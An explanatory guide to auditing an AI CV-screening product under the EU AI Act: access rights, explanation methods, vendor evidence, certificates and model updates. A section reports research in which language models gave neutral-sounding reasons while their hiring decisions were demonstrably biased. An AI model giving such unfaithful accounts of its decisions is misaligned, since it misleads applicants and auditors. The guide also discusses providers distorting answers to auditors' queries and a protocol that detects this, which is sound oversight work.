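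*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) was written when outside auditors of leading models had, as far as the public knew, only black-box access and a few documents. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that black-box results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of, and that the auditor cannot examine the parts of a system separately. Suppose the CV-screening product hides names before passing a CV to the language model. It would pass a test with paired names, but the auditor could not tell whether the model would be biased if it received a name. That bias would matter if the product hid the name at the top of the CV but missed it in an email address.

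*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because it provides evidence about the specific system under audit. Outputs come from that system, whereas its documentation may describe an earlier version or a plan the developer never carried out. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access is not enough, which is compatible with treating it as a minimum.

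#### An example of what white-box access adds

Later research shows more concretely what an auditor could gain from looking inside a model. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide which candidates to interview. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests. But when they added realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The differences favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

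In one experiment, researchers added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymised CVs. Some CVs listed Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The university affected the models' decisions. A black-box test could have shown this effect, but not whether the models had inferred the candidate's race or were reacting to something else, such as the university's prestige.

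To investigate, the researchers changed the models' internal calculations:

1. They gave a model texts about people of different races and recorded its activations, the intermediate numbers that it calculates while reading.
2. They averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gave them a direction, a pattern in the numbers that varies with race.
3. While the model read a new CV, they moved its activations along this direction to the midpoint between the groups.
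4. They compared its decisions with and without this change.

The change greatly reduced the effect of the university, even though the researchers had found the direction using artificial texts that did not come from CVs. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race, although the same direction might also carry information about prestige. Across all the experiments, the method reduced bias to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1.

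An auditor would have to suspect race before looking for its signal, so the method cannot produce a full list of what influenced a decision. It also requires access to the activations, which companies that rent out their models do not normally give to customers. The vendor in the CV example rents its model from such a company, so it probably could not give the employer white-box access.

More access would still leave some questions open. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. The paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

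### Explaining one rejected CV

There are also methods for explaining a single decision with black-box access. Suppose the system gives a sales applicant 46 points and suggests rejecting anyone below 50. She has two years of experience and a career break. The auditor prepares three other versions of her CV and averages several runs of each:

| Version of the CV | Score |
|---|---|
| Five years of experience, no break | 70 |
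| Five years of experience, break | 60 |
| Two years of experience, no break | 64 |
| Two years of experience, break (her real CV) | 46 |

Feature attribution methods divide a score among the details of the input. One of them, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work fairly. Here it starts from the reference CV, which scores 70, and adds the applicant's details in every possible order. If the break is added first, it lowers the score by 10 points, and the shorter experience then lowers it by 14. In the other order, the experience lowers it by 6 and the break by 18. SHAP averages the results, attributing 14 points to the break and 10 to the experience, which together account for the full difference of 24. A CV with ten details has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the software usually estimates the averages.

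Another method, LIME, creates variants of the real CV and gives more weight to those most like it. It then fits a simple equation in which each detail adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. If each changed detail halves a variant's weight, LIME attributes about 15 points to the break and 11 to the experience. The two methods give slightly different results because the break lowers the score more when experience is short, and each method averages over that effect differently.

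A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the outcome, and here there are two. Without the career break, the applicant would have scored 64, and with five years of experience she would have scored 60. The employer could truthfully tell her that three more years of experience would have been enough, without mentioning that she would also have passed without the break. An auditor who reviews counterfactual explanations should therefore ask how the software chooses among them.

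The results also depend on how the auditor sets up the comparison. If the reference CV had included a career break, SHAP would have attributed nothing to the break. Some variants are also misleading, because software that deletes a job to measure the effect of experience may create a gap in the CV and so measure the effect of the gap as well.

Casper and colleagues consider black-box explanation methods "often unreliable". A company may also have an interest in the result. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations concealed discrimination. The auditor should at least choose the reference CV and run the comparison independently of the vendor. Even then, these methods show how the score responds to the chosen changes, not how the model calculated it.

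### "The reasons it gives for a score are the true ones"

The language model writes the reasons that the CV-screening product prints; they do not come from SHAP or LIME. A reason is faithful if it reflects what drove the score, but it can sound sensible without being faithful.

The auditor should first ask the vendor whether the model writes its reason before or after it gives the score. A reason written afterwards, or in a separate request, cannot have influenced the score. If the model writes the reason first, it may have influenced the score, but it can still leave out something else that affected the score.

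Karvonen and Marks found omissions of this kind. In some of their tests, the models wrote brief reasoning before deciding whether to interview a candidate. Even when the decisions were demonstrably biased, the models consistently gave neutral-sounding justifications, so someone who read only the reasoning would not have detected the bias.

If the interview rates of two groups differ by 12 percentage points on otherwise identical CVs, group membership changed the outcome for at least 12 candidates in 100, but the stated reason may still have been accurate for the rest. The models were from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may give more complete explanations, but an auditor would need evidence of that for the specific product. The bias can also change with the model, since *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias reversed direction between model generations.

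*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence from mostly older models. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the name, title and pronouns on 300 CVs. Three of four models gave the male version a higher salary estimate when acting as an ordinary recruiter, and one of four did so when acting as a senior expert. The same change rarely affected how many adjectives of warmth or assertiveness the models used in a written rationale for the candidate. So a salary estimate may be biased even when the wording of the rationale shows no sign of it. However, the models wrote the rationales in response to a separate request, and the study did not test whether a rationale explained the salary.

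An auditor can use paired CVs to contradict management's claim that the printed reasons are complete. If adding a career break to an otherwise identical CV repeatedly turns an invitation into a rejection, but the printed reason is only "limited sales experience", then the reason omits a detail that decided the outcome.

Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor would have to show that nothing else affected the score, and a CV contains too many details to test in every combination. White-box methods would not solve this, because they find only the signals that someone looks for. So if the auditor finds no omission, they cannot tell whether the claim is true.

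Management could instead make a narrower claim, that correcting the weakness named in the printed reason raises the score in at least 90% of rejections. To test a rejection for "limited sales experience", the auditor adds sales experience and changes nothing else in the CV. If the score rises in 190 of 200 randomly chosen rejections, the rate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%, which supports the claim. The board would then know that the printed reasons usually affect the score, though they may omit other factors.

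### What does the employer have to explain to an applicant?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets some people affected by a decision demand an explanation from the deployer. The decision must rely on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken".

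This wording does not clearly require the employer to explain the model's internal calculations. The decision is the employer's, so if a recruiter read the CV and recorded their own reasons, the employer can give the applicant those reasons and say how the score affected the process. If the recruiter copied the model's printed reason, the employer can give the applicant only that text.

An auditor can check a sample of these explanations against the records. An explanation that describes the score as "one factor among many" is misleading if the recruiter never opened the CV. The reasons should also match what the recruiter wrote when making the decision, because an employer can easily write a more convincing reason after a complaint.

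The level of detail the law requires is less certain. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, telling the sales applicant only about her experience would be inadequate, because she could not challenge the system's treatment of her career break. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. In an opinion described by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, an adviser to the EU's highest court read the corresponding right in data protection law as covering both the method of calculation and "the reasons for a certain result".

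Verma and colleagues note that the Act provides no specific rules or techniques for making a system explainable in an audit. A vendor that advertises "Article 86-compliant SHAP explanations" is therefore promising something the Act does not define.

The start date is also unclear. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. An employer that receives a request for an explanation before then should ask its lawyers whether the right already applies.

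### Who may look inside?

The Act gives some organisations much more access than others. The table shows what each could obtain in the CV example.

| Who | Access under the Act | Conditions | In the CV example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Instructions for use, and any logs it controls | None | The employer receives these |
| Notified body | Documentation and data sets, then further tests, then the trained model | Stricter at each step | Not involved, because the vendor assesses itself |
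| Market surveillance authority | Documentation and data sets, then source code | Stricter for source code | Can request these from the vendor |
| European Commission | The general-purpose model, possibly including its parameters | A formal decision | Can evaluate the language model inside the product |

The deployer's main source is the instructions for use. It has no general right to see the technical documentation, the prompt or the model. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, so that description is where to look for how the product generates its reasons.

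Annex VII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a notified body access in stages. The body examines the technical documentation and, where necessary for its task, has full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can then require more evidence or further tests, and must test the system itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. It can request the trained model, including the relevant parameters, only after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

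Market surveillance authorities can examine the product after it goes on sale. The EU AI Act's *Article 74* gives them full access to the provider's documentation and development data where their work requires it. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess the system's compliance, and if checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Source code may show how the vendor prepares CVs and what its prompt contains, but it may reveal little about the language model, whose behaviour depends mainly on parameters that Article 74 does not mention.

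Under the amended Article 77, published on EUR-Lex, national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body investigating a complaint could therefore see parts of the vendor's file that the employer's own auditor has never seen.

The European Commission has the deepest access, but only to general-purpose models. Under *Article 92* of the EU AI Act, its AI Office may evaluate a model if other information is not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what a developer may have to provide, including source code, parameters, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can request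 every level of access that the developer's own employees have. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. However, an evaluation would concern the language model and its developer's duties, and might not cover how a recruitment product uses the model to score CVs.

None of these provisions gives internal auditors access. Verma and colleagues write in one place that the Act requires AI developers to establish an internal audit function, and in another that it recommends one, but the access rules contain neither the requirement nor the recommendation. An internal auditor's access therefore depends on the board's mandate and the company's contracts. An auditor who is refused the prompt cannot invoke Article 74, but the refusal belongs in the report to the board.

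### Can the auditor trust the answers?

The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access to the model where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. One reason is that a provider could distort the results of a black-box test if it recognised the auditor's queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the system treats the auditor like any other user.

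Godinot and colleagues designed an audit protocol to make distorted answers harder to hide. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of test cases, and the provider answers all of them. The auditor then retrieves a smaller, secret selection of the answers using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides which items someone takes from a database. Because the provider does not know which answers the auditor will retrieve, it would have to falsify many more answers to conceal the same unfairness.

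False answers are easier to detect when there are more of them. Suppose the auditor includes 50 cases whose normal answers are already known, for example from an ordinary customer account, and the provider cannot recognise these cases. The auditor has about a 22% chance of catching at least one false answer if 0.5% of all answers are false (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), and a chance above 99% if 10% are false.

The protocol requires no changes to the model, and Godinot and colleagues describe the auditor's extra work as minimal. However, the provider must agree to take part and must answer more cases than the audit uses. The researchers assume a regulator that can impose this, whereas an internal auditor would have to negotiate it with the provider. The protocol protects only the measurement, so it would not reveal why the system favours one group.

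Godinot and colleagues compare it with two other approaches. Zero-knowledge proofs let a provider prove a claim about its model, such as that it meets a fairness measure, without revealing the model. They offer strong guarantees, but typically need the provider's active cooperation and can require a lot of computing power. Secure hardware can also protect an audit's integrity, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer, and the provider has to run its system on suitable machines.

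An employer has an easier safeguard because it uses the system every day. If the auditor calculates selection rates from the suggestions that recruiters received last quarter, the vendor could have distorted those rates only by changing how the system treated real applicants. Paired test CVs offer similar protection if they arrive through the careers website with ordinary applications. If the contract allows it, the auditor should tell the vendor about the test CVs only afterwards. The auditor should also withdraw them before a recruiter invites a fictitious person to an interview.

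## What can be verified about a system bought from a vendor?

The employer's auditor can send test CVs through the careers website to see how the CV-screening system scores them. These tests reveal little about how the vendor developed the product and almost nothing about the data used to train the language model. The vendor and the model developer hold that evidence, so the auditor depends on the documents they must provide and any further access the contract grants.

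### What each company must hand over

| From | To | What the Act requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Vendor | Documentation of the model, and a written agreement on further help | The developer's full technical file |
| Model developer | The public | A summary of the training content | A list of the specific works and data |
| Vendor | Employer | Instructions for use | The technical documentation, with its full test results |

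According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the model developer's documentation must give vendors "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with the Act. The Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents. Most are details an engineer needs to connect the model to a product, such as input formats, the licence and acceptable uses. One item covers the training, testing and validation data, including its type, its origin and how the developer selected and cleaned it.

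This list omits evaluation results, which are part of a fuller file, described in Annex XI, that the developer gives to the AI Office on request. Punzi and colleagues argue that vendors need some of the information that only the authorities can demand, such as details of the training process and the reasons for design choices. A vendor that is refused evaluation results could argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without them. The wording of Article 53 supports that argument, but the vendor would be making it to a much larger company on which its product depends.

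The vendor can also use Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between it and its suppliers on the information, technical access and other help they will give it. Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (March 2026) that parliamentary negotiators wanted to extend such duties to developers of general-purpose models. The final text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, covers suppliers of an "AI model". The employer is not a party to this agreement and has no right to read it, but its auditor can ask the vendor whether it exists.

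Developers of open-source models do not have to give vendors the Article 53 documentation unless the model poses systemic risks. In return, anyone can inspect the model's parameters. A vendor that builds on an open-source model may therefore know less about its origins but be able to test it more thoroughly.

An auditor can compare the instructions for use that the vendor gives the employer with the list in Article 13. Two items on the list apply only "when appropriate", as the European Commission reproduces them: the system's performance for particular groups of people, and information about the training, validation and testing data. Performance by group seems appropriate to include for a product that ranks job applicants, so if the instructions omit it, the auditor should ask the vendor to explain why in writing.

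The vendor holds the technical documentation required by Annex IV and does not have to give it to the employer. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as covering the system's purpose, design, use of data, testing procedures, performance, risk management and monitoring after sale, which is most of what the employer's auditor would like to read. The paper recommends freezing each version of such documents so that a later reader can reconstruct how things stood on a given date. A vendor that won't share the file should still be able to give the date and version number of the one for the product in use. If it can't, the auditor has reason to doubt that the vendor keeps the file up to date.

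### How far do trade secrets go?

Article 53 makes the documentation for vendors subject to trade secret law. Article 25(5) does the same for the help an original provider must give a company that has taken over its role. Article 25(5) does not mention the written agreements between a vendor and its suppliers, but general trade secret law still applies to them.

These provisions protect information from disclosure, but they do not excuse a vendor from complying with the Act or prevent it from sharing secrets voluntarily under a confidentiality agreement. If a vendor refuses to send its prompt, the auditor can propose reading it at the vendor's office without taking a copy. An outside firm could also read it and state in writing whether it contains any instruction about career breaks. The auditor should record which claim each refusal makes impossible to verify, because the board learns very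 little from a note that "the vendor was uncooperative".

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, point out that other industries have intellectual property to protect and still give auditors access. Their examples are IT auditors, who see a company's internal reports, and regulators who inspect medical device makers. This is a good argument for wider access in general, but the IT auditors usually have the audited company's cooperation and the regulators have legal powers. A customer's internal auditor has neither unless the contract provides for it.

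### How much is each document worth?

Vendors often answer an auditor's questions with a folder of documents. As with records of controls, it helps to ask whether each document would look different if the product were bad.

| Document | Who stands behind it | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing claim | Vendor | What the vendor promised | Whether it is true |
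| Instructions for use | Vendor, under a legal duty | Which uses, limits and accuracy the vendor has declared | Whether the accuracy holds for this employer |
| Declaration of conformity and CE marking | Vendor, after assessing itself | That the vendor accepts legal responsibility | Whether the product complies |
| Test report | Vendor or a laboratory | How one version performed on one set of CVs | How it performs on other applicants |
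| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | That the vendor's management of AI meets the standard | How the product behaves |
| Independent assurance report | Accountancy firm | That certain controls existed, or worked over a period | Everything outside the report's criteria |

Comparing the brochure with the instructions for use takes almost no effort. If the vendor promises "bias-free hiring" in the brochure but warns in the instructions that it did not test the product on applicants over 60, the employer should rely on the instructions. The employer can also ask the vendor to put the promise in the contract, where a false statement would have consequences.

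**Certificates.** ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It requires an AI policy, clear responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. A certification body checks whether the organisation meets these requirements, and can do so without testing the product on any CVs. The certificate is therefore decent evidence that someone at the vendor is responsible for assessing risks, but not that the product's scores are accurate.

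The auditor should read the scope printed on the certificate, because the certificate may cover a different product or only one of the vendor's offices. The auditor should also request the "statement of applicability", in which the vendor lists the standard's controls, says which ones it applies, and explains why it left out the rest.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies, covering their auditors' competence and how they plan and carry out these audits. A certificate from a body accredited under it deserves more trust than one from an unknown firm, but it covers only the management system. Neither standard creates a presumption that the vendor complies with the Act, whereas EN 18286 does for quality management.

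**Assurance reports.** In an assurance report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a vendor's controls. Many software vendors have a SOC 2 report, which follows American standards. A "type 1" report covers only the design of the controls on a particular date. An auditor who needs evidence that the controls worked needs a "type 2" report, which also covers their operation over a period, often six or twelve months.

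Even a type 2 report may not cover what matters to the employer. SOC 2 criteria concern subjects such as security, availability and confidentiality, so a product that discriminates could still receive a clean report. The report may also exclude the vendor's suppliers, including the company that runs the language model. It usually lists controls that the accountant assumed customers would operate themselves, such as closing the accounts of recruiters who leave. An employer that has never read that list may not be operating those controls.

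### Getting more through the contract

An audit clause gives the customer, or someone it appoints, the right to examine the vendor. A clause that allows "reasonable audits" invites an argument later about what is reasonable. For the CV-screening system, it would be better to name the evidence:

- the prompt, with a history of its changes
- test results for each language and group, with the number of CVs behind each figure
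- a test account that works exactly like the live product
- interviews with the people who tested the product
- the vendor's help in obtaining information from its suppliers

A vendor cannot grant access to the language model if its contract with the model's developer doesn't allow it.

Employers can base such a clause on existing examples. Punzi and colleagues mention model clauses that a network of public buyers of AI produced with the European Commission's support, as well as samples from the Society for Computers and Law. The European clauses require the supplier to cooperate with audits. They are meant for public bodies, which can make them a condition of a tender. A private employer can copy the text, but a vendor with hundreds of customers may refuse to sign it.

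Several customers can improve their position by pooling an audit. If 20 employers use the same product and an audit costs €60,000, each pays €3,000, and the vendor has to host the auditors only once. A pooled audit works best for what all customers share, such as the prompt and the vendor's testing. It will not cover how each employer has configured the product or how its recruiters use it.

Financial firms have a stronger position under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on IT risk in finance that has applied since January 2025. If an outside IT service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, anyone it appoints and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, including the right to copy relevant documents on site. A vendor that wants a bank's business for such a function therefore has to grant these rights.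 DORA's detailed rules also allow pooled audits and certificates, but over time a firm may not rely only on certificates and the vendor's own reports.

But not every system a bank buys qualifies. Credit scoring is probably a critical or important function, while recruitment usually isn't. A bank's internal auditors may therefore be able to inspect the vendor of its credit-scoring model but have no more access to the vendor of its CV-screening system than auditors at any other employer have.

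### Do the parts work together?

Much of the evidence from a supply chain concerns one part at a time. The developer tests the language model, the vendor tests its software, and the employer checks its own procedures. Davis and colleagues reviewed published work on AI audits to see how far it examines the connections between these parts. They screened 4,259 documents and included 58 that treated integration as a central concern, seven of which dealt with hiring.

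Even in this selected group, only 10% of the documents assessed compatibility, meaning whether the connections between parts work properly, while 69% assessed technical performance. Many presented a model's measured performance as that of the whole system. Fewer than a third covered general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI. Those that did usually assessed the model and the finished application separately, and the developer and the company using its model rarely worked together on the audit.

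The percentages are only a rough guide to practice. About two-thirds of the documents proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one, and the searches date from November 2024. Some studies may also have tested connections under another name, such as robustness. About a quarter of the documents discussed outside vendors' involvement, but that figure does not measure how often vendors agree to an audit.

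But the distinction matters in the CV example. Suppose the vendor's parser, which extracts the text from a CV, reads 97% of CVs correctly, and the language model gives the right suggestion for 95% of those. Then only about 92% of all CVs pass both steps (0.97 × 0.95), and neither component's test report would contain that figure.

The errors may also affect the same people. If the parser jumbles the dates in two-column CVs, the model's input will include career breaks that never happened. Both components could pass their tests, yet most applicants with such CVs would get a score based on false information. The auditor should ask whether the vendor tested the product on files as applicants upload them or on clean, prepared text.

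The employer adds its own parts to the system, such as a careers website that may cut off long CVs and a threshold below which recruiters rarely look. The vendor has probably never tested its system with them. Only the employer can do so, by following applications from upload to decision.

### "Its training data were suitable"

Management says the system's training data were suitable, as Article 10 requires. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data sets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, with as few errors and gaps as possible. Data sets can meet this standard in combination, so a gap in one does not prove a breach.

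The standard may not apply to the language model's training data. Under Article 10(6), if the development of a system does not use techniques that involve training AI models, the requirements cover only its test data. The vendor in the example may have trained nothing and only written a prompt for a rented model. Punzi and colleagues, whose checklist covers this kind of product, apply Article 10 only to the test data. A stricter reader could object that the product still depends on a trained model, whoever trained it. Until the authorities or a court decide, the auditor should tell the board that the claim may assume a legal duty the vendor does not have.

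#### What documents can establish

The vendor can say whether it trained or fine-tuned a model on CVs (fine-tuning means further training of an existing model). If it did, it should have records of where the CVs came from, who labelled them and how it looked for bias. The vendor's internal auditor could check these records, but the employer's auditor will normally see only a summary unless the contract provides for more.

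For the language model, the vendor should have the Annex XII information on the type and origin of the data. The employer can read the developer's public summary, but it is of limited use for this purpose. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act copyright template* reports that developers need not detail the specific data and works they used. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* focuses on people with legitimate interests to protect, such as copyright holders. A publisher may learn from a summary that the developer collected text from news websites, but an employer will not find out how the model came to associate certain schools or career paths with good candidates.

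Voluntary disclosure rarely fills this gap. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score developers on 100 indicators. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about in the December 2025 edition. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, but the researchers had revised the indicators, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

The vendor's test data are a better target. The employer can compare them with its own applicants, and Article 10 covers them on either reading. Suppose the vendor reports 95% accuracy on 1,000 CVs, of which only 20 were in Polish. The system got 96% of the other CVs right but only half of the Polish ones. At an employer where 30% of applicants write in Polish, the expected accuracy would be about 82%:

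0.7 × 96% + 0.3 × 50% = 82.2%

An auditor can do this calculation only if the vendor gives separate results for each language. The figure is also uncertain because the test data included only 20 Polish CVs, and such a small number is a reason to doubt that the data were representative.

#### What tests can establish

The employer can test whether the system works for its own Polish applicants, which for most practical purposes matters more than the training data. But the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim about the training data, because a system may perform well despite gaps in that data or badly for unrelated reasons.

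Suppose Polish CVs score lower than English translations of the same CVs. The parser may misread Polish letters, the prompt may favour fluent English, or the model may have been trained on too little Polish text. The auditor can check the parser by resubmitting the Polish CVs as plain text. If the gap disappears, the parser probably caused it. If not, the vendor can change the prompt and repeat the test. If the gap persists after both changes, that suggests a weakness in the model, which could come from its training data, its training method, or both.

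#### What remains undecidable

The employer cannot establish whether the language model's training data as a whole were representative of job applicants or free of errors, and the vendor usually can't either. The verdict on the original claim is therefore "undecidable", and more work by the auditor would not change it.

Management could claim instead that the vendor tested the product on at least 200 CVs in each language the company recruits in, and that accuracy was at least 90% in each. The vendor's test report can contradict this claim, but it isn't enough to support it, because the vendor wrote the report. The auditor should also inspect a sample of the test CVs and their results. Real CVs contain personal data, so the vendor may have good reason to show them only on its premises or with the names removed.

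### When does the employer become the provider?

An employer that changes the system may take on the vendor's duties, and it then needs far more evidence than a deployer does. Schnurr (2026) works through several recruitment cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a Brussels think tank. The first involves a retailer whose screening product passed its assessment for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs.

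| What the employer does | Does it become the provider? |
|---|---|
| Uses the product for internal promotions too, with attendance and performance data, and adds analysis of applicants' videos | Probably |
| Uses the unchanged product for all its vacancies | Unclear |
| Regularly retrains the product on the past year's applications | Unclear |
| Changes the scoring weights and the cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear |
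| Builds its own tool that ranks CVs with a general-purpose AI system | Yes |
| Lets recruiters summarise CVs with a general assistant but rank applicants themselves | Unclear |

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) also counts an employer that builds an agent to sift CVs as a provider. It says that off-the-shelf tools with a specific function generally cannot be substantially modified. In Schnurr's retailer example, however, adding new data and video analysis to a bought product would probably be a substantial modification. Schnurr also warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of general assistants into providers. The think tank's members, which include Microsoft and Apple, supported the series of papers, and companies that sell such assistants would benefit from a high threshold. The warning may still be right, because asking for a summary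 of one CV is very different from building a ranking tool.

Whether a change is substantial depends partly on what the vendor planned for in its original assessment. The employer cannot normally read that assessment, but Article 13 requires the instructions for use to list any changes that the vendor determined in advance. The auditor can therefore compare the product's configuration history with the instructions. If the instructions allow customers to set the cut-off anywhere between 40 and 70 points, a change from 50 to 60 is unlikely to make the employer a provider. If attendance data is not mentioned in the instructions, adding it is a warning sign. The more narrowly a vendor defines its product, the fewer changes customers can make without having to reassess it themselves.

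An employer that becomes the provider must prepare the technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment and sign the declaration. It also gains the right to the original provider's documentation and technical access, and the amended Article 25 now requires the original provider to disclose known limitations and failures. A deployer that only wants to read the documentation would be unwise to become the provider for that purpose, since it would take on all the provider's duties.

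The exception for providers that have clearly ruled out high-risk uses matters most to employers that build their own tools. A clause ruling out those uses makes much more sense for a general-purpose chatbot than for a recruitment product, which is already high-risk. An employer that uses such a chatbot to rank CVs may still be able to get the Annex XII information from the model's developer, but it would have to rely on its own tests for the rest of its technical file.

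## How long does an audit finding stay true?

Suppose the employer's auditor finds in January 2028 that the CV-screening system agrees with experienced recruiters on 90% of applicants. In February, the vendor switches the product to a newer language model. The 90% figure applies to the old model, and nobody has measured how often the new one agrees with recruiters. Findings about controls also go out of date, but people usually notice when their department drops an approval step. Recruiters may not notice a change made on the vendor's servers, because their screen can look the same.

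### What can change after the test

| What changes | Example | Who has a record of it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The vendor moves to a newer language model | The vendor and the model's developer |
| The prompt, tools or settings | The vendor rewrites its scoring instructions, or the employer lowers the cut-off | The vendor for its prompt, usually the employer for its own settings |
| What the system has learned | The vendor retrains a ranking component on recruiters' recent decisions | The vendor, if it keeps each version |
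| The applicants | A new job board attracts more career changers | Nobody records a change, but the employer has the applications |

Developers often sell access to a language model under a general name, which they can switch to a newer version at any time, and under dated names, which keep referring to the same version until the developer retires it. A vendor that uses the general name may not know when its own product changed.

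Even a dated version of a model can behave differently from one week to the next. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the AI company Anthropic reported that a routing error had sent some requests for one of its models to misconfigured servers. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of that model's requests. The company's evaluations did not detect the decline that users reported.

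Two versions can also run at the same time. Schnurr notes that AI companies compare versions by randomly sending some users to the new one. Two people who apply for the same job on the same day could then get scores from different versions.

A further problem is that a system learning from recruiters' decisions has also influenced them. If it marks down applicants for career breaks and the recruiters follow its ratings, the next round of training data will contain few successful applicants with career breaks.

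Accuracy can also fall when nobody has touched the system. Suppose it is right about 93% of applicants with sales experience and 73% of career changers. If 15% of applicants are career changers, its overall accuracy is 90%. If a new job board raises their share to 40%, accuracy falls to 85%:

0.6 × 93% + 0.4 × 73% = 85%

The auditor can check whether the applicants or the product changed by resubmitting CVs that the system scored in January. If the scores are the same, the applicants have probably changed. If the scores are different, something in the product has changed.

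### Which changes require a new assessment?

According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a change to a system already on the market is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The provider must then carry out a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), even if only the current deployer will keep using the system.

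The vendor of the CV-screening product assesses itself, so it decides whether its update was substantial, and it bears the cost if it decides yes. The wording gives it some discretion. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, whereas under Article 3 the change must affect compliance. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, so a customer who relies on the recital has the weaker argument.

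As an exception, changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the vendor determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the system's performance must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

Replacing the language model is not learning in this sense, but the vendor may still have planned for it. If the instructions for use list "regular model updates" among the planned changes, the auditor should ask how much accuracy may shift and which tests the vendor runs before release. Unless the vendor specifies both, the phrase could cover almost any new model.

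Schnurr discusses the case of a vendor that swaps the model inside a recruitment product and significantly changes its accuracy. If the vendor did not plan for this change and needs a new assessment, it may be able to reuse existing tests and documents for the aspects that the change does not affect. The EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr draws on, allows manufacturers to do this.

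The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from May, address a different question. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines on modification should list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing guidance on medical software does, with numerical thresholds where feasible. Until such guidance exists, an auditor can check that the vendor decided in writing, before release, whether each update was substantial, but whether the decision was right is a question for lawyers.

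### Changes that matter to applicants but not to the law

A lawful update to a hiring system can change which applicants get an interview. The European Commission says in its FAQ that "in principle, the evolution of an AI system does not have legal implications", although providers of high-risk systems should anticipate such changes in their risk management.

Suppose the screening system's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 55 and a standard deviation of 12, and the employer rejects most applicants who score below 50. About 34% of applicants fall below that cut-off. The vendor then releases a planned update that ranks applicants in the same order but scores everyone four points lower. The vendor's tests show no loss of quality because the ranking is as good as before. But the employer has not changed its cut-off, so about 47% of applicants now fall below it, or about 1,300 more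 people in a pool of 10,000.

Schnurr describes a similar case in a hospital. One vendor updates a system that estimates surgical risk, following a plan it declared in advance, and the estimates for elderly patients improve. A second vendor's alarm system uses those estimates to decide how closely to watch each patient. The alarm system was validated on the old estimates, so it may now perform worse, although neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

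The use can also change while the product stays the same. An employer that starts using the product to choose staff for promotion gets the same score for the same CV as before, so rerunning old CVs would not reveal the change. But recruitment and promotion are separate uses in Annex III, and Schnurr reads the Act as implying that a move from one listed use to another is substantial. The auditor has to look for such a change in the list of departments that have accounts.

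### Who has to watch for changes?

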